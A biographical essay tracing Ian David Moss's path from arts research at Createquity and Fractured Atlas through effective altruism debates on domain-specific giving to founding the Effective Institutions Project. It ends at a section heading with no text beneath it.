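# Ian David Moss: from arts research to the Effective Institutions Project

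## Music, Yale, Createquity and Fractured Atlas, to 2017

Ian David Moss is an American strategist and adviser to philanthropists. He leads the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), which does research and advises donors on how to influence powerful institutions. EIP now works largely on AI governance, the laws, norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Moss came to this work from the arts, by way of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Well before then, he relied on the theory of change, an explicit account of how a programme's activities should lead to its goal.

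Moss started out as a musician. In October 2007, in the first post of a new blog, he introduced himself as a composer and singer who had been a "computer geek" until he discovered music at 17. He had written two "rock symphonies" as senior projects in high school and college. He had also founded a chorus called C4, in 2005, and an electric chamber ensemble in which he sang through a guitar effects processor. Julian Bryson later wrote a doctoral dissertation on C4's history and structure. Moss earned his living raising money for arts organisations. *Meet the bloggers*, a short biography from Grantmakers in the Arts, the association of American arts funders, lists him as development manager at the American Music Center. He took a BA at Yale and returned for an MBA, which he finished in 2009.

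During his MBA he interned in the performing arts programme of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, one of the larger American grantmakers. In a 2013 post for Fractured Atlas, the arts service organisation that later employed him, he recalled finding hundreds of pages of research at the foundation on the arts and economic development. He had thought he knew the topic, and hardly anyone in his professional circles knew the research existed. Much of his work over the next decade seems to be a response to that discovery.

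### Createquity

In WESTAF's *Interview with Ian David Moss* (2017), Moss told the arts blogger Barry Hessenius that the most frequent early commenters on his blog, Createquity, were his girlfriend and his father. In 2009 he designed an independent study on arts policy as part of his degree and assigned himself posts to write for it. The study led to the Arts Policy Library, a collection on the site to which later contributors added entries. That autumn Grantmakers in the Arts made him the first official blogger of its annual conference, and professional grantmakers began to read him.

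Other writers joined in 2011 through the Createquity Writing Fellowship. Each fellow wrote at least four articles in a semester, one of them for the library, and Createquity counts 14 fellows between 2011 and 2014. In 2014, Moss and his co-editors relaunched the site as a think tank. Its new mission was to identify the most important issues in the arts and what anyone could do about them, mostly by pulling together existing research. They ran a crowdfunding campaign and began paying contributors. At its peak, Createquity had 12 paid team members and 25 volunteers, and Moss often worked on it for more than 30 hours a week on top of his job.

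The work was slow because a research feature took hundreds of hours, whereas a blog post had taken between three and 15. At the end of 2015, Moss estimated that the first six target areas alone might take decades at the current rate. Grants were small. Createquity reported $15,000 from the Robert W. Deutsch Foundation and $5,000 from the Howard Gilman Foundation that year. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation then paid for a business planning process, and the consultants proposed a two-year "Synthesis Project" in which outside contractors would carry out 20 investigations under the team's direction. No funder agreed to support it. In October 2017, on the site's tenth birthday, Moss announced that it would close. Createquity awarded a prize for arts research in its last year and stopped operating at the start of 2018. Moss counted seven completed investigations and ten feature articles. The site's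 closing summary gives "nearly a dozen" investigations, but Moss's figure seems safer because it comes with a count of the articles.

Moss blamed the way arts funding works. Most arts funders give only within one city or region, and Createquity could not win grants even in Washington, its nominal home, because its services were not local enough. The few national funders mostly avoid paying general running costs. A long line of arts think tanks had failed before his, which gives his explanation some support. But readers did not pay either. In a little over a year, the donation form at the foot of every post brought in one unsolicited gift, and an appeal to the whole mailing list produced more unsubscribes than clicks. Moss thought funders had to step in because knowledge is a public good, which people can use without paying. This is standard economics, but it makes it hard to tell a public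 good that nobody will pay for from a product that few people want.

### From a question to advice

Createquity published its first big investigation, "Why Don't They Come?", in May 2015. It asked how far poverty and lack of education stopped adults from experiencing the arts as consumers. To find topics, the team had begun by writing a definition of a healthy arts ecosystem, which set out what opportunities should be open to whom. Createquity's *Our Recommendations for Arts Researchers and Those Who Pay Them* (2017) explained that each gap between that definition and the present day became a possible investigation. The team chose among them using its own intuitions and experience, reader polls and the views of an advisory council.

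The authors found that richer and better educated people were more likely to go to cinemas, sporting events and even social dancing, as well as classical concerts, theatre and art museums. Poorer Americans, however, watched a lot of television. Moss concluded that arts organisations should not rely on free or cheap tickets as their main way of reaching poorer audiences, and the team went on to study how television affects people's wellbeing.

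The evidence reasonably supports the advice, but not conclusively. Cinemas and stadiums also charge for entry, so price could explain why their audiences are wealthier. The pattern in social dancing is harder to explain by price alone, since it can cost next to nothing.

Moss admitted at the end of 2015 that the method had a deeper problem. Createquity existed to find the most important issues in the arts and wanted to study those first, but it could only learn how important a topic was by studying it. He mentioned quantitative techniques that might rank topics in advance but said they posed formidable problems, so Createquity chose its subjects partly by hunch.

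In December 2017, with Createquity about to close, Moss finally answered donors' repeated question about where to give by publishing recommendations for arts philanthropists. He warned that they mixed formal evidence review with informed opinion and logical inference.

His most general advice to funders was to look at what everyone else is funding before choosing a role. He suggested they assume that every other funder is less strategic than they are, and that filling the gaps is therefore up to them. He knew this sounded arrogant, but he cited a study that Hewlett commissioned, in which only 16 per cent of major individual donors gave with impact as their motive and 4 per cent called an organisation's effectiveness the key driver of a gift. He also wanted grants to carry fewer restrictions, because funders who specify the solution too early leave gaps in the system as a whole.

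The most pointed recommendation was to stop paying for grand buildings. In 2013 the philosopher Peter Singer had argued in the *New York Times* that a donation to prevent trachoma, a disease that can blind people, does at least ten times as much good as the same donation to a museum wing. Arts bloggers were furious. Moss, whose site also interviewed Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the museum wing was a good choice of target. He drew on *Set in Stone*, a large review of American arts construction between 1994 and 2008. The average project cost at least $21 million in 2005 dollars, performing arts centres ran over budget by an average of 82 per cent, and the supply of facilities exceeded demand during the building boom. Foundations were spending somewhere between 10 and 38 per cent of their arts budgets on capital projects. This is good evidence that many such buildings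 are bad investments. Moss went further and said there was an argument that they are the single worst category of arts philanthropy, but he did not compare them with the other categories, which he would have needed to do to support that claim.

He had several other places to put the money:

- Research, and above all synthesis of existing research. Only 2 per cent of foundation arts dollars went to research and evaluation of any kind. Moss said openly that he was biased here.
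- Advocacy to restore cuts to arts education, which had fallen hardest on low-income families and on black and Latino children. He rated the evidence of benefit as good for children in general and suggestive for disadvantaged ones, and he warned that the field was already crowded.
- Programmes for older adults and for people in clinical settings. Createquity's 2016 review of the benefits of the arts had found some of its strongest evidence here, with singing in particular reducing anxiety and depression. Nearly a quarter of Americans aged 55 and over in persistent poor health had wanted to attend an exhibition or performance in the past year and could not. Moss knew of no American foundation with more than $1 billion in assets whose arts programme made these groups its main audience.

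The last recommendation, which he called more speculative, concerns issues outside the arts. Moss had promised his colleagues that if the most important issue in the arts turned out not to be an arts issue, he would say so. By 2017 he thought that health care, inequality, structural racism and rapid technological change shaped the arts so much that funders should presume a problem is not specific to the arts until someone shows otherwise. That autumn he told Hessenius that AI could "wreak societal havoc" in the coming decades, chiefly by destroying jobs, and mentioned in passing that it might threaten humanity's existence.

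### Fractured Atlas

For most of its life, Createquity was a sideline to Moss's day job at Fractured Atlas, a nonprofit technology company that helps artists with the business side of their work. His main early project there was Archipelago, mapping software originally designed for the Hewlett Foundation's cultural map of the San Francisco Bay Area. It aimed to show who makes art in a region, who engages with it, where it happens and what makes it possible, by combining tax records, arts organisations' financial reports, venue listings, grants and audience data.

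The hard part was deciding what counts as an arts organisation. Most researchers used the activity codes that come with American tax data. An October 2011 Createquity post explained that Fractured Atlas did not, because the codes miss universities, churches, radio stations and social service agencies that put on a good deal of art. An Irvine Foundation report had noted that more than a quarter of the organisations in California's main arts finance database did not appear on a broader list of nonprofits with arts codes. So the staff checked organisations one at a time against their websites, tax filings and event calendars. They recorded whether each was primarily an arts organisation, which of six disciplines it touched, and which it mainly identified with. They listed the Boys & Girls Clubs of San Francisco under all six, since nearly a third of the clubs' activities involved the arts. Community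 centres and environmental groups also appeared often in grant records as recipients of arts money.

A study for the service organisation Dance/NYC went after another group that the usual data leave out. Many artists never set up a nonprofit of their own. They use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity takes in tax-deductible donations on a project's behalf. Moss, Blake and Harwell (2012), in *Discovering Fiscally Sponsored NYC Dancemakers*, combined the records of five sponsors, covering more than 250 dance projects. Outside one full-service programme, each sponsor's projects averaged less than $16,000 in yearly expenses. They also looked thrifty:

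| | Sponsored projects | Dance nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on programmes | 83% | 72–83%, depending on size |
| Fundraising cost per dollar raised | 4 cents | 5–20 cents |
| Marketing cost per audience member | $0.28 | $0.53–$9.15 |

In his Createquity write-up, *Discovering Fiscally Sponsored NYC Dancemakers* (2012), Moss cautioned readers against concluding that sponsorship makes dance companies efficient. The nonprofits in the comparison all had budgets of at least $25,000, while most of the sponsored projects had less, so size alone might explain the difference in efficiency. The projects had also reported their own figures, and not every sponsor collected the same data.

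Maps and surveys of this sort describe a field but don't show whether its programmes work. Moss took up that question in his most widely discussed piece from these years, a May 2012 essay on the Fractured Atlas blog, which argued that "creative placemaking" had an outcomes problem. Creative placemaking is the policy of using the arts to revive towns and neighbourhoods. The National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the federal arts agency, promoted it, and nearly a dozen foundations had formed a partnership called ArtPlace to fund it. Moss drew his criticism from Mark Stern and Susan Seifert, two University of Pennsylvania researchers who had evaluated an earlier attempt to regenerate three American communities through creativity. They found that the organisers knew what they were putting in and what they hoped to achieve, but had only a vague idea of how one would lead to the other. Moss thought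 the newer programmes also lacked such an explanation, known as a theory of change.

The following year he put the same demand to his own employer. In *Fractured Atlas as a Learning Organization*, Moss (2013) conceded that Fractured Atlas had been telling the whole field to use data while running itself mainly on managers' intuition. That October he announced a two-part pilot to run until the summer of 2014. Every programme would write a theory of change, and these would feed into one for the whole organisation. Six staff members would also learn a method from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. The method starts with a decision where the right answer is unclear and a mistake would have serious consequences. The group puts probabilities on what it does not know, works out the value of knowing more, and only then decides what to measure.

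People are bad at estimating probabilities, so the six began with trivia tests. Each person answered numerical questions with a range and said how sure they were that it contained the right answer. They were, in Moss's words, "pretty awful". Over four rounds, only one of the six was ever right more often than predicted, according to Createquity's *Fractured Atlas as a Learning Organization* (2014). The last round went better, mostly because people had learned to give very wide ranges when they had no idea. These results are in line with decades of psychology research. Trivia scores can't establish whether better calibrated staff then made better decisions for Fractured Atlas.

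Moss was Research Director at Fractured Atlas in December 2012, Senior Director of Information Strategy by July 2013, and Vice President, Strategy & Analytics by December 2016. He left in 2017 to work as a consultant.

### Is value in the arts too subjective for this?

In both jobs, Moss held that money for the arts should follow research into what matters most. He told WESTAF that most arts research is not very valuable, because arts organisations commission it to prove their worth to funders. Such research shows that the arts do good, but not how to spend the money. He also thought researchers were asking the wrong question. People would make art whatever happened to arts funding, he reasoned, so researchers should ask what society gains by subsidising nonprofit arts organisations in particular.

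In February 2018, Moss addressed the objection that value in the arts is a matter of taste, and that no study could show a string quartet to be worth more or less than a mural. His article *Seeking Truth to (Em)Power*, published by Grantmakers in the Arts, opens by asking how anyone can judge what is true in so subjective a field. He conceded that many of the questions that matter most to grantmakers are hard to measure, that the great majority of the publications his team read did not change their views at all, and that people are very good at holding on to their existing beliefs. If evidence could not improve decisions, paying for it would be a mistake.

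He bases his case that it can improve them on his own experience. The findings on attendance surprised him and convinced him that cheap tickets were not a cure-all. He had known vaguely about research on the arts and health but did not take it seriously until Createquity's review persuaded him that funders were neglecting older adults.

Both examples show that important parts of arts policy, such as who attends and whether singing eases depression, are matters of fact. But the objection was about value, and these facts do not tell a funder how to weigh a choir in a care home against a new symphony. Moss needed a common measure for that, and Createquity used wellbeing, a broad idea of quality of life that includes pleasure and delight as well as health and income. He told Hessenius that what ultimately matters is how satisfied people are with their lives, not whether the arts help directly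 or indirectly. He accepted that if economic security does more for life satisfaction than the arts do, it deserves more attention. But his argument gives no reason to reject the view that a great piece of music has worth apart from anyone's satisfaction.

Clinical programmes may also seem more effective than others partly because they are easier to study. Moss himself said that the best research on the benefits of the arts clusters in places like hospitals, where researchers can control the conditions. Clinical programmes may still be worth funding, especially if hardly anyone else is funding them, but this weakens the inference that they do more good than programmes nobody has managed to test.

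### Evidence of influence

Createquity's closing page quotes an anonymous former policymaker who credited the site with influencing local, state and federal policy. Moss's biographies from 2016 onwards claim that frameworks he helped create had guided nearly $100 million in grants, and a 2017 version names the Hewlett and Doris Duke foundations among the funders. The figure is Moss's own, and "guided" is too vague to show how much the frameworks affected the grants.

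Other people's actions are better evidence. The placemaking essay drew published replies from ArtPlace and several arts writers. A response on ArtsJournal called it thought-provoking and took up its complaint about the missing steps between the arts and economic development. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* covered the dance study, and SMU DataArts' *Majority of NYC dancemakers are fiscally sponsored* (2012) reported its findings. Dance/NYC returned to the subject five years later, and its *Advancing Fiscally Sponsored Dance Artists & Projects* (2017) lists Fractured Atlas as lead research partner, with a different firm doing the research. The Mellon Foundation's *ArtsJournal Archives* page lists the planning grant as "Createquity Business Planning" among the awards to Fractured Atlas. Using figures the NEA had given him, Moss reported that Createquity's features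 drew more page views than the agency's flagship research publications.

People in the field read Moss, argued with him and sometimes paid him, but he had set a stricter standard, that research should change decisions. In the Grantmakers in the Arts article, he complained that funders constantly told him how important data was, yet he rarely heard of research leading them to a decision they would not have made anyway. The closest example in his own record is probably ArtsWave, an arts funder that, by his account, organised its entire grantmaking process around data with Fractured Atlas's help.

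## Effectiveness within any cause, and the move to consulting, 2014–2020

Moss had followed GiveWell since it started, at about the same time as Createquity, and he gave to the charities it recommended. In the spring of 2014 he interviewed its co-founder Elie Hassenfeld and Hassenfeld's colleague Tim Telleen-Lawton. According to Createquity's *Interview with GiveWell* (2014), Moss's team had been arguing about whether effective altruism in the arts was an oxymoron, and he wanted to know what the two men thought.

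The worry came from cause neutrality, the principle of choosing which problem to work on by how much good can be done, not by prior attachment. Someone who has already settled on the arts seems to break that principle. Telleen-Lawton saw no contradiction, because some uses of money set aside for the arts will still do more good than others. Hassenfeld also saw nothing wrong with someone deciding they could contribute most in the arts and then trying to do as much good as possible there.

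Hassenfeld was less sure that the arts needed more money. In 2012, donors had given roughly $14 billion to the arts and $19 billion to international aid, and he asked Moss to name something that funders were failing to pay for. Moss argued for subsidy on the grounds that a purely commercial market would lose much of the most interesting work and give poorer people less chance to fulfil themselves through art. Hassenfeld said he would class the second reason as a matter of inequality in rich countries. His reply is awkward for anyone defending the arts as a cause, because the reasons most likely to persuade an outsider tend to belong to some other cause.

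### "All causes are EA causes"

Two years later Moss took the argument to effective altruists themselves. Moss (2016), in *All causes are EA causes*, a post on the movement's main online forum, argued that insisting on cause neutrality would drastically limit the movement as it grew. He wanted it to encourage "domain-specific effective altruism" as well, meaning the search for the most impact within a cause or place one already cares about. He gave four premises:

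1. Emotion plays a large part in most people's giving, and this is unlikely to change in our lifetimes.
2. It is easier to persuade people to value impact within a cause they care about than to persuade them to value impact and also take up a new cause.
3. The domain-specific kind need not compete with the cause-neutral kind, since it reaches people who would otherwise reject or ignore effective altruism.
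4. It could increase the total good the movement does, for example by making more donors effective, building links with foundations, and hedging against the chance that the movement has picked the wrong causes.

For the first premise, Moss cited the 2010 Hewlett-commissioned study, in which 4 per cent of affluent donors put effectiveness first and only 3 per cent researched effectiveness to choose between organisations. He generously estimated that there were 10,000 effective altruists in the United States. If 69 per cent of 250 million adults give to charity, the movement would have to grow to about 500 to 700 times its size to match even those small shares of donors.

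The study supports the first premise well but counts against the second. Most of these donors were presumably giving to causes they already liked, yet they did not look into which organisations were effective. Moss himself mentioned that the Hewlett Foundation had closed a programme meant to make donors want better information, largely because of results like these. So donors may resist evidence about their favourite causes almost as much as they resist changing causes.

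He offered his own household as a counterexample. He and his wife gave about 50 per cent of their charitable budget to GiveWell's recommendations, 25 per cent to fighting homelessness in Washington and 25 per cent to the arts. Neither was willing to give up the local or the arts share. They would gladly have used an evaluator like GiveWell for either, but effective altruism had nothing to offer them on that half of their giving.

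The post's best argument reworks an example from *Doing Good Better*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill praised a doctor who ran a hospital during the Rwandan genocide and sorted patients by need. Moss pointed out that this doctor was in charge. He thought effective altruists are more like one employee among fifty in a hospital with no leader, where most of the staff will only treat patients they already know. The employee might persuade two or three colleagues to treat everyone by need. She can save more lives if she also asks the others to sort the patients they know by need, and she can still make the bigger request first.

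A second analogy works less well. Replacing a truck that does 7 miles to the gallon with one that does 10 saves more fuel than replacing a 30-mpg car with an electric one, so Moss suggested that improving the most wasteful fields might do more good than backing only the best. The fuel comparison is right for a fixed distance, but a donor has a fixed budget, and the good it does rises in direct proportion to the good done per dollar. Going from 7 to 10 units of good per dollar therefore adds less than going from 30 to 60. Moss did say his conclusion required many more potential domain-specific altruists than cause-neutral ones, and his case depends on that condition.

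### Thirty-three donors for one

Most of the people who replied agreed that the world would be better if arts donors cared about effectiveness. They doubted that effective altruists should spend their time on it. One commenter, apparently Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, supposed that a donated dollar did the following amounts of good:

| Where the dollar goes | Units of good |
|---|---|
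| Typical US charity | 1 |
| Good US charity | 10 |
| Typical international charity | 20 |
| Cash transfers to the very poor (GiveDirectly) | 30 |
| Biomedical research, US policy advocacy | 100 |
| Best international charities | 300 |
| Good work on movement-building, advocacy or existential risk | 1,500 or more |

Moving a donor from a typical US charity to a good one gains 9 units per dollar, while moving the same donor to the best international charity gains 299. Someone would therefore have to persuade about 33 people to give better within the United States to match the gain from persuading one person to change cause, and the commenter thought that one person would be easier to find. Against the bottom row of the table, the ratio is about 167 to one.

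These illustrative numbers can be combined with the donor study. Suppose every donor gives the same amount and starts from a typical charity. If the 4 per cent who care most about effectiveness all moved to the best international charities, they would add about 1,200 units for every hundred donors overall. If the other 96 per cent all moved to good charities at home, they would add about 860. Moss was right that the neglected majority could matter a great deal, but the example favours his critics because reaching that majority would mean persuading 24 times as many donors.

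Moss replied that some people have much more influence than others. He ran a publication with about 10,000 followers, so he said it would be "trivial" for him to move 49 arts donors to better arts charities (the figure in an earlier version of the calculation). The commenter conceded that someone with 10 to 100 times the usual leverage in a field could reverse the result, and that the movement might have underrated such differences. Moss's point is fair, though Createquity's own appeals for money suggest he was too confident about his readers. Asking people to redirect a gift may be easier than asking for a new one.

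Another commenter went much further and guessed that a leading deworming charity did between 10,000 and a million times as much good as the best arts charity. The researcher Carl Shulman found this implausible. He noted that GiveWell rated the deworming charity at only 5 to 10 times the direct benefit of cash transfers, and he thought cash transfers might have a multiplier of 30, but not 100, which gives a combined multiplier of 150 to 300. He was also confident that the best arts projects did more good than giving their beneficiaries the cash. His example was looser copyright, which would let people enjoy old works and make new ones from them.

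Moss was intrigued, and said the exchange showed how a field could gain from taking part in the movement. He added that cash transfers to poor people in Africa might even be the best way to support the arts, and that arts donors would take this better from an organisation with roots in the arts. Shulman then said that if "the arts" means all art over all time, the best way to help is probably to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), since most art would lie in the future. He had assumed that Moss meant something narrower, like art for one's own community now.

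Deciding how broadly to define a domain is a problem for domain-specific effective altruism. If the definition is broad, donors are led back to the priorities effective altruists already have, and their attachment to the domain no longer affects what they choose. A narrow definition preserves the role of that attachment but rules out many of the best options. Moss did not say how broad a domain should be, and I doubt there is a principled answer, though in practice donors usually have some idea of what they would count.

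Another commenter asked what was wrong with Moss's own split, since giving half to top charities and enjoying the rest seemed better than giving everything to moderately good ones. Moss answered that the movement ought to care about "the rest" too. On the table's figures, improving all of the other half from typical to good would gain 450 units for every $100 the household gave. Shifting $1.50 of that half to the best international charity would gain about the same. Moss's case depends on that $1.50 being unavailable to that charity, as he said it was.

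He also denied that his plan would take much time from existing effective altruists. He imagined a network of groups for particular causes and places, staffed mostly by people already working in them. At Createquity, he said, he was the only one who even "borderline" considered himself an effective altruist. This answers much of the objection about time, but not the worry that a looser movement would lose the shared values that hold it together. Moss replied to that worry that everyone should recognise domain-specific effective altruism as subordinate.

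### "In Defense of Pet Causes"

In 2017, Moss made the case again, this time to professional philanthropists, in a Stanford Social Innovation Review article called "In Defense of Pet Causes". He wrote that someone who cares most about Seattle could look for the most cost-effective ways to improve it. He conceded that giving without such restrictions was more virtuous, but said that everyone's charity has limits, including Peter Singer's. Moss thought effective altruists were wrong to treat a gift to a lesser cause as though its results did not matter.

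The article also distinguishes this from ordinary strategic philanthropy, in which a funder simply pursues its own goals well. The domain-specific altruist ties those goals to a wider idea of wellbeing. One of Createquity's principles was never to support the arts at the expense of the rest of society.

Moss relied more here on an argument about risk. Estimates of impact are very uncertain, he argued, and no sane investor would put everything into one company. But investors spread their money because losing it all would hurt them badly, and a donor trying to do the most good in expectation has less reason to. Moss's stronger point is that there may be better causes that nobody has researched properly. One of his critics on the forum had already replied that the efficient way to find them is to research causes directly. This seems right to me, although people inside a field may notice things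 that outsiders miss.

Readers' replies in the Stanford Social Innovation Review discussed specific cases. Christopher Corliss compared the $40,000 cost of training a guide dog with a $20 operation to reverse blindness from trachoma, and likened gifts to his own high school to birthday presents for friends. Moss asked if it made no difference whether the school spent the money on financial aid for poor students or on replacing a perfectly good gym. Caroline Fiennes, who had advised donors for about 15 years, sided with Moss. She wrote that an uncle had begun giving to dementia charities at about 85, after his wife died of dementia, and that telling such a man to buy bed nets might stop him giving at all.

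The most useful reply came from Kellie Liket, a co-founder of the Dutch donor community Effective Giving. She said the movement was already doing what Moss wanted. Founders Pledge, for example, advised entrepreneurs on whatever causes they chose. Moss had not known this, despite discussing his ideas with dozens of effective altruists. Liket also reported that almost all her members gradually came to accept cause neutrality after they had practised judging charities by results. If that is typical, domain-specific giving is a good way into the movement. But people who join a group devoted to effective giving are not typical donors, and many of her members moved their arts spending out of their charitable budgets, which may not have directed any extra money to better causes.

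### Consulting

By then Moss was leaving the arts. He left Fractured Atlas in 2017 and became an independent consultant, later using the name Knowledge Empower. Because he changed fields and became self-employed at the same time, he had to rebuild his network from scratch, and he has advised others not to make both changes at once.

Moss (2021), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum, described three of his projects:

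- **Creative Victoria, 2018.** With a firm called BYP Group, he wrote theories of change for two grant programmes at this Australian state agency. He also helped nine grantees plan how to evaluate projects that used the arts to address problems such as poor mental health.
- **Democracy Fund, 2018–20.** Over more than 18 months he built a framework for assessing risk, trained more than 35 staff in forecasting and decision analysis, and recommended changes to the approval process for nearly $40 million in yearly grants.
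- **Omidyar Network, 2020.** He advised on a learning plan that would hold teams accountable for good decision-making habits instead of for outcomes alone, and helped with a framework for responding to the uncertainty of the COVID crisis.

These descriptions are his own. They list what he delivered but don't show whether the grants improved. He acknowledged that he had to take whatever work he could find at first, and that impressive clients were not always the ones he helped most. Some of his most successful projects were for smaller or less sophisticated organisations that let him experiment.

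Moss saw that people often became too attached to one solution. A founder might think of a software platform, for example, and never ask whether something else would solve the problem better. Moss had clients set aside their existing programmes for a moment and work backwards from the goal.

His work had shifted from producing evidence to asking why people didn't use it. In *Smart Decision-Making*, a feature in the spring 2020 Stanford Social Innovation Review, Moss, Coffman and Beer argued that gathering evidence does not by itself make decisions wiser. They partly blamed a lack of time and training, but also the way organisations are set up and their failure to ask questions that bear on a decision. This was close to his old complaint about arts funders, but the diagnosis was more practical.

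One of his remedies was the decision inventory. In *Free low cost decision support services for the EA community*, Moss explained that each member of a team nominates upcoming decisions, and the team then sorts them into tiers, giving more attention to those that are complex, uncertain or high-stakes. He adapted the inventory from a technique that the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group used in large companies, and tried it with the Walton Family Foundation and Houston Arts Alliance, among others. He had seen the need for it in one of his own projects, when a routine discussion about advisers revealed a disagreement over whom the organisation was trying to reach. If the team hadn't stopped to notice this, it would have settled its strategy without meaning to.

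The inventory is meant to help a team match the analysis to the stakes. *Decision making for impact a guide*, which appears to be Moss's work, suggests considering a quick quantitative model when an individual has more than about $25,000 at stake, or an organisation more than about $50,000. The guide calls it "pretty irresponsible" not to attempt one when the stakes reach about $250,000. The model generates thousands of possible futures from people's estimates, and the guide recommends combining it with the Hubbard method that Moss had piloted at Fractured Atlas.

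I think the general advice is sound, and the inventory takes only a few hours. The dollar thresholds are cruder, because how much analysis a decision deserves also depends on whether new information could change the choice and whether the decision sets a pattern for years. The guide does tell readers to consider how reversible a decision is and who it affects, which helps. The evidence for the inventory is Moss's experience with clients, with no comparison between teams that used it and teams that did not.

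### The 2020 election

In 2020 Moss applied similar methods to party politics. He was part of the Landslide Coalition, a giving circle (a group of donors who research and give together) that wanted a decisive Democratic victory over Donald Trump. About half its members came from effective altruism. Moss (2020) reported in *Recommendations for prioritizing political engagement in the 2020 US elections* that the group had directly moved more than $315,000 and influenced another $1.1 million. One of its main recommendations was Working America, a union-affiliated group whose persuasion methods it estimated to be 8 to 10 times as cost-effective as a gift to the Biden campaign. Another was the effort to win the Texas House before states redrew their electoral maps.

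Peter Hurford, a researcher in the movement, doubted that a team of non-experts could so easily find what professional campaigns had missed. He thought it would probably take more than 4,000 hours, and the circle had spent about 350. Moss replied that a team might find options in the top 10 to 20 per cent in a couple of hundred hours, though finding the very best could take as long as Hurford said. He also admitted that their work on volunteering was only preliminary.

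An earlier post about the circle had drawn so many downvotes that Moss withdrew it. In the comments on *Introducing Landslide Coalition an EA themed giving circle*, Wei Dai argued that partisan politics is far from neglected, tempts people to keep going, and makes unbiased discussion very hard. Moss agreed about the temptation but thought this election was important and winnable enough to be an exception. He suggested that a council of trusted figures could decide when the movement should get involved. The circle was, in effect, domain-specific effective altruism for Democrats. It never compared political gifts with GiveWell's charities, and Moss said he was not suggesting that people who already gave substantially to those charities should switch.

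### Cause neutrality for himself

By March 2021 Moss was helping to develop improving institutional decision-making as a cause within effective altruism. He told the forum that his career had changed direction "pretty radically" over the previous five years, and that the movement's way of thinking had a lot to do with it. He still held that nobody should have to accept cause neutrality before taking part, and he thought many people give and choose careers from a mixture of altruism and self-interest. But he had come to embrace cause neutrality himself. He said he had found this "very empowering" and wished he had done it sooner.

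## Founding the Effective Institutions Project and choosing institutions, 2020–2022

Improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) means making powerful institutions' decisions technically better and better aimed at the general good. It became one of effective altruism's priorities in 2017, when Jess Whittlestone profiled it for 80,000 Hours and argued that better decisions at important institutions could help with almost every other problem. Moss started a Facebook group on the subject in 2018, and it had nearly 900 members by the end of 2020. People interested in IIDM held their first official meetup at effective altruism's London conference in 2019. In December 2020, after a year of informal exploration, Moss, Clayton and Green announced a volunteer working group to coordinate the field. By May 2021, the group was called the Effective Institutions Project.

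Vicky Clayton was a data science manager at the What Works Centre for Children's Social Care, and Laura Green had co-founded and run EA France. They launched the group with Moss, and their first funder described all three as its leaders. Neither the announcement nor the funder's report calls anyone a co-founder, but all three could reasonably be called that. Moss had started the Facebook group himself, and the first grant mostly paid for his time.

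That grant was for $20,417. The group had asked for $70,000, but the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), which supports projects that build up the movement, was not comfortable with so large a commitment. The money allowed Moss to work part-time for three to four months on a method for identifying the world's key institutions. One online listing dates the grant to January 2021 and mistakenly gives the amount as $70,000. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports a second grant of $25,000 to complete the list itself. The two grants add up to $45,417, which fits the total of "over $45,000" by July 2022 on the EA Forum's *Effective Institutions Project* page. The first large sum came from outside the movement in 2022, when the Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for core support through the Nine Muses Foundation.

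### What counts as a better decision

The founders took their account of a good decision from decision analysts, who judge the process and not the result, since a good choice can turn out badly through bad luck. It has six parts:

1. **Framing.** Is the team clear about which decision it has to make now?
2. **Goals and values.** What is it trying to achieve, and how should it weigh competing goals?
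3. **Options.** What could it do, and what are the advantages and disadvantages of each course?
4. **Information.** What evidence could change its mind?
5. **Reasoning.** How do all the considerations combine into one judgement?
6. **Commitment.** Will it carry the decision out in full?

Moss had worked mostly on the fourth part at Createquity and had moved towards the first in his later consulting. But a tobacco company could do well on all six parts, so the second half of the founders' definition of IIDM was to bring important decisions into line with effective altruist values.

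A commenter called Sam, who had worked in government, doubted that poor methods were the main problem there. Sam said officials had plenty of advice and tools for making decisions, but a leader could disregard vast amounts of analysts' work and choose whatever suited a friend, a party donor or the leader's own finances. Sam expected more from improving institutions than from improving decision-making.

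Earlier in the same exchange, Moss had called this a false dichotomy, because an institution affects the world through the sum of its decisions. He added that the dozens of organisations he had seen from the inside had formal roles and training for strategy, operations and evaluation, but hardly any support for decision-making. His experience was of mission-driven organisations, though, and governments were bound to rank high on any list of powerful institutions. Also, if everything an institution does is a decision, the word doesn't help anyone choose between training the analysts and changing who becomes the leader. The founders had listed political incentives and leadership selection among the things they might improve, so the two sides differed mainly in emphasis.

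### The scoping survey

In 2021 the group asked people what the field ought to cover, and Clayton, Perera and ibatra171 (2021) reported the answers of 74 respondents in *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*. Of the 67 who described themselves, about nine in ten belonged to the effective altruism community, and about nine in ten lived in North America, Western Europe or Australia. Nearly half worked in a related field. A quarter had substantial experience in government and policy, but nobody had a background in AI safety or machine learning.

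| Field | Fully in scope | At least somewhat in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-institution governance, leadership and culture | 77% | 100% |
| How people make decisions, at all levels | 68% | 96% |
| Decision support in governments and international bodies | 67% | 90% |
| Using evidence and data | 60% | 95% |
| Group dynamics | 52% | 100% |
| Monitoring and improving performance | 36% | 90% |
| Knowledge about the future | 27% | 86% |
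| Individual judgement | 25% | 84% |
| Setting goals and strategies | 23% | 62% |

These answers support Sam's view of the field, with governance at the top and individual judgement near the bottom. They give less support to the second half of the founders' definition. Setting goals came last, and most of the 43 people who commented on the definition disliked its phrase about alignment with effective altruism. They mainly feared that it would put outsiders off, though several thought the field should simply help institutions pursue their own preferences.

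Respondents also scored possible activities from 0 to 5. The only activity with a median score of 5 was a synthesis of existing evidence on what works, and the EA Infrastructure Fund soon paid the research group READI $29,226 for a review of that kind. Only 9 per cent of respondents gave top priority to funding recommendations, which later became a large part of EIP's work, and only 4 per cent gave it to comparing IIDM with other causes. Many respondents had presumably chosen the cause already, which may explain the surprisingly low interest in comparison within a movement that values cause neutrality.

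### When better decisions do harm

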